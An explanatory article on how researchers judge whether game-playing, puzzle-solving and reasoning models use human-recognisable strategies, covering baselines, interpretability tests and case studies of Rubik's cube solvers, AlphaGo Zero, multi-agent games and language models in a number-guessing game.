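# Do reasoning models develop problem-solving strategies that people recognise, and how are such strategies identified?

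## What a strategy is, and how an apparent one can mislead

People who study how neural networks play board games, solve puzzles and do mathematics often see what look like familiar strategies. A chess network seems to look several moves ahead. A Rubik's cube solver repeats a manoeuvre that human cubers know by name. A language model partway through a calculation writes that it should check the last step, then starts again. Descriptions like these attribute a strategy to the system, and some machine-learning research tries to find out when they are right. Researchers count patterns in the moves, read and alter the numbers inside the network, and compare the system before and after training. Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to infer how children add from their behaviour.

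### What counts as a strategy

A strategy is a method that a solver uses on many different problems and that can be described without listing each move. Suppose four cards numbered 1 to 4 lie in a row, out of order, and the aim is to reach 1 2 3 4 in as few swaps of neighbouring cards as possible. One strategy is "smallest card first", which means moving the 1 to the left end, then the 2 next to it, then the 3 next to the 2. This rule can be stated in one sentence and works for a row of any length.

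A single clever swap is not a strategy, because its merit depends on the one row in which it occurs. Memorised answers are not a strategy either. A program could store the right swaps for each of the 23 disordered rows and never make a mistake, but the only full description of its method would be the list itself. General skill is also distinct from strategy, since a success rate measures how well a program sorts without showing how it sorts.

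The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, borrows a criterion from Daniel Dennett that sharpens the contrast with memory. A pattern in some data is real if a finite description compresses the data better than listing everything would, and predicts with a reliability well above chance. "Smallest card first" meets both conditions if the program really follows it, while the 23-line list fails the first because it doesn't compress the data.

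In psychology, a strategy must also be optional. *Strategic Competence* (Ostad, 1997), a review of research on children's arithmetic, uses the psychologists Siegler and Jenkins's definition of a strategy as any procedure that is "nonobligatory and goal directed". A driver who shifts from first gear to second has a goal but only one way to reach it, so the shift is a procedure and not a strategy. A child faced with 4 + 3 has several ways to get the answer. In the card puzzle, the row 2 3 1 4 has exactly one two-swap solution, which happens to put the 1 in place first, so a program that finds it has not shown a preference for placing the 1 first. Siegler and Jenkins also count recall from memory as a strategy if the child could have used other methods, whereas researchers studying machines usually need to rule recall out.

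Some strategies apply to only one kind of task, like a sequence of steps for adding two numbers, while others, like checking how a solution is going, apply almost anywhere. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) covers strategies of intermediate breadth. It uses a library of 30 templates based on competition guidebooks and standard works on problem solving, and a solution typically has three to five strategies.

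### Why one solution proves little

Suppose a program sorts the row 4 3 2 1 by moving the 1 into place, then the 2, then the 3. Sorting that row takes six swaps, and there are 16 different six-swap solutions. Only one follows "smallest card first", but a program that chose among the 16 at random would still produce it one time in 16, and a program that had stored this one answer would produce it every time.

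*Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about people. Someone who applies the rules of deduction correctly in one proof looks like a logical reasoner. But if that was the only success in a thousand attempts at similar propositions, an observer would have to withdraw the description. The person need not succeed every time, since human mathematicians make mistakes. The paper's agents were trained on a grid game of keys and locked boxes, where the strategy is typically implicit and an observer has to infer it from many games.

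Even a pattern across many solutions can suggest the wrong strategy. Ostad recounts a 1972 experiment in which Groen and Parkman timed first-graders on simple additions. They compared three procedures: counting out both numbers, counting on from the first, and counting on from the larger. Counting on from the larger predicts that 3 + 6, 6 + 3 and 4 + 3 take equally long, because each needs three counts, and this procedure fitted the children's times best. Adults' times fitted the same pattern, which at first suggested that they counted the same way, only faster. On closer inspection, adults seemed to recall about 95 per cent of the answers and count only for the rest.

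### Two families of system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. For each input, every layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer.

Some systems learn by playing against themselves or by solving puzzles. A standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Such systems need a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates how good a position is. Earlier versions of the program used a separate network for each, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). A tree search, which runs outside the network, tries out sequences of moves. It uses the policy to choose which sequences to explore and the value to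 judge the positions they lead to.

The network starts with random weights. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search that runs 1,600 trials before each move. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to be closer to the search's choices, and its value estimate to be closer to the actual winner. The better network improves the search in the next round. Their first run took about three days and 4.9 million games.

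The search program is common but not essential. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without a search program or an explicit model of the game. Its play looked like planning, and the researchers wanted to find out whether the network was planning or following complicated rules of thumb.

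The other family consists of language models. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes turning a base model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, each with a chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes before its final answer. For mathematics, a fixed rule compares the final answer with the correct one, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward also covers the layout of the response, but nobody grades the reasoning. On the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The chains of thought grew longer and came to include what DeepSeek calls reflection and an "aha moment". Language models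 trained to write a long chain of thought before answering are called reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to most recent progress on reasoning benchmarks.

The families overlap. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, combines a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a tree search inspired by the AlphaGo line of systems. *Reap* (2026) takes a similar approach with a much smaller model and the proof-checking language Lean. Its analysis suggests that training with search made the model better at using auxiliary lemmas. That would be an improvement in strategy, to which the network, the search and the training text could each have contributed.

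### Four rival explanations

The problem itself may force a pattern that looks like a deliberate strategy. Of the 23 disordered rows of four cards, nine have only one shortest solution, and in all nine that solution follows "smallest card first". Similarly, the 1 never moves to the right in any shortest solution to any row.

An apparent strategy may come from the search program rather than the network. All the shortest solutions to a row are equally good, so a search that keeps the first of several equal options will choose whichever it lists first. If it happens to list swaps by the smaller of the two numbers, it will produce "smallest card first" without any contribution from the network. In real systems, the search can account for a large share of the performance. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 points with its search and 3,055 without, on a scale where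 a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network was still strong on its own, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion using search. But training pulls the network towards the search's choices, so a habit that began in the search can end up in the network.

A language model's training text may have contained the strategy. Programming textbooks teach "smallest card first" as selection sort, and a model that writes that it will bring the 1 to the front may be repeating what it was trained on. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that these included a significant volume of worked reasoning, along with web pages of answers from OpenAI's models. For the later model R1, DeepSeek also had people rewrite sample reasoning in a conversational, first-person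 style before training on it. The company warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering.

Finally, an observer may attribute a strategy to a model that doesn't use it. Suppose a network always swaps the rightmost neighbouring pair that is out of order. On rows of three cards, this rule makes exactly the same moves as "smallest card first", though it doesn't keep track of which card's turn it is. An observer who had seen only short rows could confidently name the wrong rule. People can make the same mistake with written reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on worked steps unrelated to the problem solved problems about as well as models trained on correct steps. At least in that setting, readable steps were poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

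### Six tests

No single experiment addresses all four rival explanations, so researchers combine up to six tests: whether the pattern recurs, whether it exceeds a baseline, whether it was absent before training, whether it is present in the model's activations, whether altering it changes the model's behaviour, and whether it carries over to new problems.

To test for recurrence, one runs the card program on many rows and counts how often it follows the rule. The count means little without a baseline, the rate at which the pattern would appear without the learned strategy. For the card puzzle, one can calculate this rate exactly. A solver that picks at random among the shortest solutions follows "smallest card first" on about 61 per cent of the disordered rows, because many rows leave little or no choice. A score of 65 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of a learned strategy, while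 random choice among the shortest solutions does not readily explain a score of 98 per cent. The choice of baseline matters. On the row 4 3 2 1, random shortest solutions produce the pattern once in 16 tries and random swaps once in 729, so a comparison with random swaps alone would make a solver that is merely efficient seem to have learned the strategy.

To check whether a pattern was absent before training, a researcher attaches the same search program to a network with random weights. If the pattern still appears, training did not create it. For a reasoning model, the natural comparison is the base model. A pattern that appears in the base model may still have been learned, but from text, and reinforcement learning has at most made it more frequent.

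Researchers can look for a concept inside the network, in its activations, with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that they train to read a concept from the activations, such as "the smallest card not yet in place". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to represent activations using a few active features out of many, hoping that each feature has one meaning.

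Probes and sparse autoencoders can both find patterns that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could partly tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that random networks can also score well on measures of how interpretable their sparse features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder random, and it still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. Internal evidence therefore needs its own baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw Sokoban board to see how much of the answer it could work out without the network's help. The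 card puzzle would need the same control, because anyone can identify the smallest misplaced card by looking at the row.

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the choice of move, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In the card puzzle, one might take the row 4 3 2 1 and patch in activations from a row where the 1 is already in its correct place. If the network now starts moving the 2 while the 1 is still at the far end, whatever the patch changed helps to determine the moves. A null result is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain redundant pathways, so disabling one may change nothing even though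 the network was using it. It also notes that a patch can produce its effect through a pathway that was inactive before.

Testing a network on new problems is the best protection against mistaking memory for a strategy. Networks can be large enough to memorise random labels, as Freeborn notes, so a network could score perfectly on its training rows by storing a list of answers. If it is trained on rows of up to five cards and tested on rows of eight, it cannot have stored answers for any of the 40,319 disordered rows of eight. Longer rows also expose the observer's mistake about the rightmost pair, because the two rules start to diverge at four cards. From 4 3 2 1, both rules make the same first two swaps, which leave 4 1 3 2. "Smallest card first" then swaps the 4 and the 1, while the rightmost-pair rule swaps the 3 and the 2. Failure on the longer rows would be less conclusive than success,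 since a network might follow the rule on every row it can represent but be unable to represent an eighth card.

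## Counting repeated move patterns in Rubik's cube solvers

The Rubik's cube is a convenient place to look for human strategies in a machine, because cubers have names for their manoeuvres and anyone can calculate roughly how often a short manoeuvre should occur by chance. In 2018 a group at the University of California, Irvine presented DeepCube, a program that learned to solve the cube without training on human solutions. The group reported that its strategies resembled those of the best "speed-cubers", who solve the cube against the clock. A stronger version, DeepCubeA, followed in 2019. Newer solvers outperform both, but the group also counted patterns in its programs' moves, and the results show how much such counts can establish.

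### Training backwards from the solved cube

The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one of them is solved. A program that started from a scrambled cube and turned faces at random would almost never solve it, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, avoided this problem by scrambling a solved cube with random turns and training their network on the positions along the way.

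DeepCube's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, produces both a policy and a value. There are 12 possible moves, because each of the six faces can turn 90 degrees in either direction, and a half turn counts as two moves. To improve the network's outputs, the program tries all 12 moves from a training position. Reaching the solved cube earns a reward of 1, and any other move earns −1. The program adds each reward to the network's current value for the resulting position, and the highest of the 12 sums becomes the new target value for the original position. A cube one turn from solved should have a value of 1, a cube two turns away 0, and a cube three turns away −1. During training, the values become accurate first for positions near the solved cube, then for positions further away. DeepCube trained on about 8 billion positions in 44 hours.

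DeepCubeA has no policy. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, trained its network only to estimate J(s), the number of moves needed to solve position s. The training target is

J(s) = the smallest value of 1 + J(s′) over the 12 positions s′ that one move can reach,

with J set to 0 for the solved cube. The network saw 10 billion positions, each between 1 and 30 random turns from solved.

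Neither program had human solutions to copy, so three of the four rival explanations for an apparent strategy remain: the puzzle, the search program and the observer.

### What the search adds

After DeepCube's tree search finds a route to the solved cube, a second search looks for the shortest route using only positions the first search visited. This shortened the median solution by three moves, to 30. McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration*, the conference version of the DeepCube paper, that the second search removes moves that the next move undoes and finds slightly shorter routes between positions within three moves of each other. A three-move pattern in the final solution may therefore come partly from the second search.

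DeepCubeA uses a method called weighted A* search. The search gives every position x that it reaches a score,

f(x) = λg(x) + h(x),

where g(x) is the number of moves made so far and h(x) is the network's estimate of the number still needed. It repeatedly takes the positions with the lowest scores and tries all 12 moves from each. A low λ makes the search greedy, because moves already made then count for little. On the standard cube, Agostinelli and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and processed 10,000 positions at a time.

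The search settings greatly affect both the length of the solutions and the amount of searching. In a supplement to their paper, Agostinelli and colleagues report tests of the same trained network on 100 cubes. With λ at 0 and one position processed at a time, solutions averaged 59.30 moves and the search generated about 7,000 positions per cube. With the settings they eventually chose, solutions averaged 21.36 moves, but the search generated about 5.6 million positions per cube. On the main test set of 1,000 cubes, DeepCubeA solved every cube and found a shortest solution for 60.3 per cent of them.

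### How a conjugate works

Cubers write turns as letters: F for the front face, R for the right, L for the left, and U, D and B for the top, bottom and back. A plain letter is a clockwise quarter turn, and F⁻¹ is the same turn in reverse. A conjugate has the form a b a⁻¹, which means doing one thing, doing another, then undoing the first. In a conjugate triplet, a and b are single turns.

The sequence F R F⁻¹ turns the front face, then the right face, then reverses the front turn. The cube has 20 pieces that can change places (8 corners and 12 edges), and each turn moves 8 of them. The front and right faces share three pieces, so F followed by R affects 13. Jaap's Puzzle Page's *Useful Mathematics* traces 12 of these, five corners and seven edges, to new places. The remaining corner returns to its own place but twisted. Five of the front-face pieces were outside the right face when it turned,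 so F⁻¹ returns them to where they started, and only 8 pieces end up changed. If the last turn is F instead of F⁻¹, all 13 stay changed.

Conjugates always share the same cycle structure (MIT OpenCourseWare, *The Mathematics of the Rubik's Cube*, 2010), so a b a⁻¹ moves exactly as many pieces as b, though not the same ones.

People mostly use conjugation with longer sequences. In an example from Jaap's Puzzle Page, a cuber knows a sequence that swaps three particular edges around but wants to swap three others. The cuber moves those edges into position, runs the known sequence, then reverses the set-up moves. Counting triplets misses these longer conjugates.

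### The counts and the chance rate

McAleer and colleagues counted every triplet of consecutive moves in DeepCube's solutions to 640 scrambled cubes. The 14 most common were all conjugates. Fewer than one in ten possible triplets is a conjugate, so this result would be extremely unlikely if all triplets were equally common. But the ranking does not show what share of the moves conjugates make up, and the paper gives no counts for any other solver. The optimal solver that the group tried, which always finds a shortest solution, took more than six days on one of the 640 cubes. Herbert Kociemba's faster solver took less than a second on each cube, so its solutions could have provided a comparison, though they are not guaranteed to be the shortest.

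For DeepCubeA, Agostinelli and colleagues used a faster optimal solver and published percentages for both programs. Conjugate triplets made up 13.11 per cent of DeepCubeA's triplets and 9.15 per cent of the optimal solver's. Triplets of the form a b a, in which the third turn repeats the first instead of undoing it, were less common for DeepCubeA (8.86 per cent) than for the optimal solver (9.63 per cent).

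Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often each form would occur by chance. If the only rule is that no move may immediately undo the one before, there are 12 choices for the first move and 11 for each of the next two, which makes 12 × 11 × 11 = 1,452 triplets. A conjugate allows 12 choices for a and 10 for b, since b can be neither a nor a⁻¹. That gives 120 conjugates, or about 8.3 per cent of all triplets. The forms a b a, a a b and a b b also have 120 triplets each.

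This rate is rough because opposite faces have no pieces in common, so their turns commute, meaning L then R has the same effect as R then L. L R L⁻¹ therefore does the same as R alone, and an efficient solver would never use it. The same is true of 24 of the 120 conjugates. Commuting turns also mean that different sequences can have the same effect, such as L L R, L R L and R L L. Half turns add more duplicates, because two clockwise quarter turns do the same as two anticlockwise ones.

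Counting different effects instead of different spellings gives a better estimate. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (Rokicki and Davidson, 2014) lists how many positions lie at each distance from the solved cube, and 1,068 are exactly three moves away. Conjugates produce 96 of these, or 9.0 per cent. The other forms can be counted the same way if we assume that a solver always writes a given effect with the same spelling, with opposite faces in a fixed order.

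| Form | Example | Rough chance rate | Corrected chance rate | Optimal solver | DeepCubeA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b a⁻¹ | F R F⁻¹ | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.15% | 13.11% |
| a b a | F R F | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.63% | 8.86% |
| a a b | F F R | 8.3% | 5.1% | 5.30% | 4.96% |
| a b b | F R R | 8.3% | 5.1% | 5.35% | 4.92% |

The corrected rates are within about two-thirds of a percentage point of the optimal solver's figures for all four forms. They are even closer to DeepCubeA's figures for every form except conjugates, where DeepCubeA's share is about four percentage points above the corrected rate.

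### What the surplus of conjugates means

Agostinelli and colleagues expected conjugates to be common because cubers need them to move particular pieces without displacing others. However, the optimal solver's solutions, which are as short as possible, contain hardly more conjugate triplets than expected by chance. A solver can therefore find the shortest solutions without favouring conjugate triplets.

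DeepCubeA's preference for conjugates is also modest. Its average solution on the test set has 21.5 moves and so 19.5 triplets, of which about 2.6 are conjugates. The optimal solver averages about 1.7 conjugates, so DeepCubeA uses less than one extra conjugate per cube.

Some of the surplus conjugates could come from inefficiency. About 40 per cent of DeepCubeA's solutions are two or four moves longer than necessary, and the published percentages combine these with its solutions of minimum length. If conjugates made up 9.15 per cent of triplets in the minimum-length solutions, as they do for the optimal solver, they would have to make up about 19 per cent in the longer ones to produce the overall figure. Separate counts for the two groups would show how much of the surplus comes from the longer solutions.

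"Conjugate" may also be the wrong name for what DeepCubeA does. Cubers also use a manoeuvre called a commutator, a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹, such as F R F⁻¹ R⁻¹. With a three-move window, this counts as two conjugates, F R F⁻¹ and R F⁻¹ R⁻¹. A program that often used commutators would therefore score highly for conjugates, and distinguishing the two would require a four-move window.

### Separating the network from the search

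Even a clear preference for conjugates in DeepCubeA's solutions would not show that its network had learned that preference. The network only estimates how far each position is from solved, and a search uses those estimates to find a solution. The optimal solver uses a different search method and a different way of estimating distance, so either could explain the gap between 13.11 and 9.15 per cent.

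Any preference for conjugates that comes from the network must come from errors in its estimates, such as a tendency to underestimate the distance from positions that lead into a conjugate. If the estimates were perfect, every move on a shortest route would lower the estimate by exactly one, so all the shortest routes would have equal scores and the search would choose among them by whatever rule it uses to break ties. The network does make errors, and it overestimated the distance for about a third of 100,000 test positions.

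A control that kept the search but replaced the network would show which of them produces the extra conjugates. One suitable replacement is a pattern database, a lookup table that stores how many moves it takes to solve part of the cube, such as the edges alone. If weighted A* search guided by a pattern database also produced about 13 per cent conjugates, the search would be the likely source. A result of about 9 per cent would point to the network.

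Agostinelli and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment for another purpose. They put a pattern database designed by the computer scientist Richard Korf into DeepCubeA's search, with λ at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ran DeepCubeA itself at the same settings. They compared solution lengths, the number of positions generated and the time taken, but published no triplet counts. Comparing triplet counts would need some care, because the solutions found with the database were consistently longer, and the database search ran out of memory at λ = 0.3, well below DeepCubeA's usual 0.6.

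They also trained a network of the same design to imitate the optimal solver's distances directly. Counting triplets in its solutions would help show whether a surplus depends on backward training in particular. A network with random weights, the usual check on whether training created a pattern, would be less useful because it would give the search almost no guidance. There would be few solutions to count, except for cubes that were already nearly solved.

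### Solving mirror images

Agostinelli and colleagues also tested whether DeepCubeA treats mirror images alike. Every scrambled cube has a mirror image, with left and right swapped, and mirroring a solution to one gives a solution to the other. When they ran DeepCubeA on mirrored versions of the test cubes, the new solution was the mirror image of the original in 58.30 per cent of cases.

DeepCubeA's score does not show that it had learned the cube's symmetry, because a solver can score highly just by finding the shortest solutions. The optimal solver scored 74.50 per cent, which was higher than DeepCubeA. If a cube has only one shortest solution, any optimal solver must find it, and must find its mirror image for the mirrored cube. An optimal solver's two solutions can fail to mirror each other only when there are several shortest solutions.

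A cube and its mirror image are always the same distance from solved, so a solver that treated them alike would solve both in the same number of moves. DeepCubeA's two solutions were equally long in 69.54 per cent of the non-matching pairs, and in about 87 per cent of all pairs. In the remaining 13 per cent or so, it found a shorter solution to one cube than to its mirror image, so it had learned the symmetry only approximately.

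### The comparison with speed-cubers

McAleer and colleagues also write in the 2018 paper that DeepCube often completes a 2×2×2 block at one corner of the cube about halfway through a solution, then pairs up edges and corners before putting them in their final places, as advanced speed-cubers do. This describes a plan for the whole solution, which is closer to what people usually mean by a strategy than a three-move pattern is.

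The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence on conjugates. The paper gives only a description and one illustrated example, in which the block is complete at move 17 of 30. It does not report how many of the 640 solutions follow the plan, or how often another solver's solutions would appear to follow it. McAleer and colleagues moved the passage to an appendix in the conference version without adding a count, and the DeepCubeA paper does not repeat the claim.

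It would be easy to count how often DeepCube has a completed corner block at the halfway point of a solution. On a randomly scrambled cube, one of the eight possible corner blocks is complete only about once in 32,000 times. But positions late in a solution are not random, so the count should be compared with how often blocks appear in other solvers' solutions with the same number of moves left. If DeepCube had completed blocks much more often than other solvers, that would be good evidence of a human-like stage.

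Pierre Baldi, the senior author on both projects, took a different view of DeepCubeA. In a University of California news article, Brian Bell quotes his "best guess" that its reasoning is "completely different from a human's". Baldi reasoned that fast human solvers take about 50 moves and DeepCubeA about 20. His view does not strictly conflict with the earlier statement, which concerns a different program. The number of moves is weak evidence either way, because two solvers can follow the same broad plan and take different numbers of moves. A better reason for Baldi's conclusion is that DeepCubeA generated an average of 6.6 million positions per test cube, which no person could do.

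ALLURE, a tutoring system described in *Student Engagement in AI Assisted Complex Problem Solving* (2025), uses DeepCubeA to find sequences of moves but does not rely on it to explain them. It divides the solution into subgoals, starting with one that many beginners learn, such as the "white cross". It also uses a method that learns logical rules, which people can read more easily than a list of moves.

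### Later solvers

Researchers have since improved greatly on both programs. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to predict the last move of a random scramble, so that a solver could reverse the scramble one move at a time. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained networks to estimate how many random turns had produced a position, and combined them with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising positions at each step. They report finding a shortest solution for 98.4 per cent of DeepCubeA's test cubes, compared with 69.6 per cent for Takano's solver and 60.3 per cent for DeepCubeA. Their method also solves 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes.

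Much of that improvement came from the search. With a single network of the same size and amount of training, Chervov and colleagues found shortest solutions for 75.4 per cent of the cubes when the search kept about 262,000 positions at each step, and for 97.3 per cent when it kept about 16.8 million.

Nobody appears to have repeated the triplet count on these newer solvers, though they would allow a cleaner test. Nearly all of the solutions from Chervov and colleagues are as short as possible, so unnecessary moves could explain little of any surplus of conjugates. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) introduces a solver that offers a way to remove most of the search as well. On the smaller 2×2×2 cube, it solved every test position while keeping only one position at each step, so patterns in those solutions would come much more directly from the network.

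## Matching play to strategies people have already named

Researchers have described what machines do using terms people already had for strategies. Go players have named hundreds of opening sequences, cubers have named only a few manoeuvres, video-game players have names for team tactics, and economists have a numbered scale for how deeply someone reasons about other people's choices. Researchers' methods have included asking experts to recognise familiar play, counting behaviours with programs, and using statistical models of human reasoning.

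### Human corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero

A game of Go usually starts in the corners of the board, where players have worked out standard sequences, called joseki, that are fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, so it had no human games to copy them from, but Silver and colleagues found five joseki from professional play in its training games, including the "small avalanche" and the "knight's move pincer". They also tracked which corner sequence was most common as training went on, and described sample games from three stages of the three-day run.

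| Hours of training | What the program played |
|---|---|
| 3 | Games focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner's |
| 10 | A favourite corner sequence that included a weak move |
| 19 | Games that showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive |
| 47 | A favourite corner sequence, the "3-3 invasion", that professionals also play |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, decided by half a point |

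The program later replaced the standard 3-3 invasion with a new variation. DeepMind spokesperson Jon Fildes told Scientific American that the program came to prefer a series of previously unknown variants.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in an unusual order. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group of stones move after move, sometimes across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. They don't say how many hours into training this happened or give a test for what counts as understanding.

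The dates for the five joseki are also less informative than they look, because each marks only the first time the sequence occurred. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had tried them. It also added noise to the search to encourage exploration. Over millions of games with four corners each, many plausible sequences would occur at least once. Frequencies are better evidence of a preference, and none of the five joseki rose above 0.4 per cent. Silver and colleagues published no frequencies for any other program, so there is no baseline for judging whether AlphaGo Zero favoured human sequences.

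They also compared AlphaGo Zero's play with human play without using a list of named sequences. On positions from professional games, its network gave the highest probability to the professional's actual move 49.0 per cent of the time. For a network of the same design trained to predict human moves, the figure was 54.3 per cent. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training, and Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may be "qualitatively different to human play". The gap of about five percentage points is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero's network matched professionals on about half of all moves without training on human games, and many Go positions have several good moves.

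### Tactics in capture the flag

A joseki is an exact list of moves, so a program can search for it. A tactic such as defending a base can take many forms, which makes it much harder to count. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by grouping similar behaviour first and then naming the groups.

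Their agents played capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it home, on a map that changes each game. The agents learned from the pixels on the screen and the game's points, over about 450,000 games.

The researchers cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features covering, for example, which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 clusters. Several clusters matched tactics that human players use, such as "opponent base camping", or waiting in the other team's base for its flag to reappear.

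A five-minute game contains 150 clips per player, so the share of clips in each cluster gives a profile of how an agent plays. Camping appeared early in training. Following a teammate became very common about midway through, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end. By then, the agents' own reward systems, which also changed during training, had increased the penalty for losing a flag. Human players' profiles were closest to those of agents that had played 200,000 games, less than half of the full training. The fully trained agents won more often than strong human players.

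The profiles also help to rule out the explanation that the game's rules alone force agents to camp. Jaderberg and colleagues saw camping only in agents whose network had a second, slower-running component for tracking events over longer periods. Other agents played the same game without camping.

The names are less certain than the counts. Two agents heading for the same flag could look in clips as if one were following the other. One could test this by sending the teammate somewhere useless and seeing whether the agent still follows. People also chose the 56 features, which could leave some tactics undetected. For example, no feature records jumping, so a tactic that depended on it might not form its own cluster.

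### Strategy and counter-strategy in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gain a point if they are all out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers score the opposite. The hiders get time to prepare before the seekers can move. The agents get no direct reward for touching the objects, yet Baker and colleagues saw six strategies emerge, each a response to the one before.

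| Strategy | Games played (approx.) | Count that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | None |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes | 25 million | Boxes moved and locked in the preparation phase |
| Seekers use ramps to climb in | 100 million | Ramp movement after the preparation phase |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | Locked ramps |
| Seekers "surf" on top of a box | 380 million | Box movement after the preparation phase |
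| Hiders lock every box first | Later still | Boxes locked in the preparation phase |

The dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, the fourth stage takes 132.3 million games.

Researchers could not have identified these strategies from counts alone. Baker and colleagues point out that their movement statistic measures how far an object moved but not in which direction. Box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, which could have had many causes, so people had to watch the games to see what the seekers were doing. Watching also let the team notice a strategy nobody had listed in advance, since they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Surfing works only because the simulation lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding.

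The researchers also saw teamwork, such as hiders each bringing a box to the building site. They report, as evidence of a division of labour, that teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. However, three hiders acting independently might also lock more boxes than one, so this comparison needs a baseline without coordination.

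The strategies depended on the game's setup. Only four stages appeared when there were no walls, and only two when each team also had just one player. In those smaller games, the hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents' skills carried over to five new tasks, after resetting the last layer of each network. On one task that closely resembles fort building, making a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than networks that started with random weights and reached the same final score. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. The researchers suspect that the skills were entangled with the rest of the network and therefore hard to reuse. The agents could build forts in many random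 layouts of hide-and-seek, but there is little sign that they had learned a general method of building shelters.

### Levels of reasoning in a guessing game

Researchers can compare a language model's choices with a mathematical theory of how people reason. In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will guess at random should expect an average of 50 and pick two thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on.

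Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. The guess at level k is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which gives 50, 33, 22, 15 and 10 for levels 0 to 4. Someone who continued the reasoning forever would pick 0, the only number that nobody has a reason to change if everyone picks it.

A related theory, the cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Its single parameter, τ, is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. If τ is 1.5, a two-step player expects 40 per cent of the others to guess at random and 60 per cent to guess 33. The expected average is then 40, so the player picks 27 instead of 22.

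Older chatbots showed no sign of such reasoning. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), both ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 picked 50 in a three-player version. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) compared three standard language models with three reasoning models. They asked each model to play 100 times in separate conversations. They then calculated which mixture of levels best explained the guesses, assuming that each guess was a level's predicted number plus random error. They also fitted the same theories to data from earlier experiments with people.

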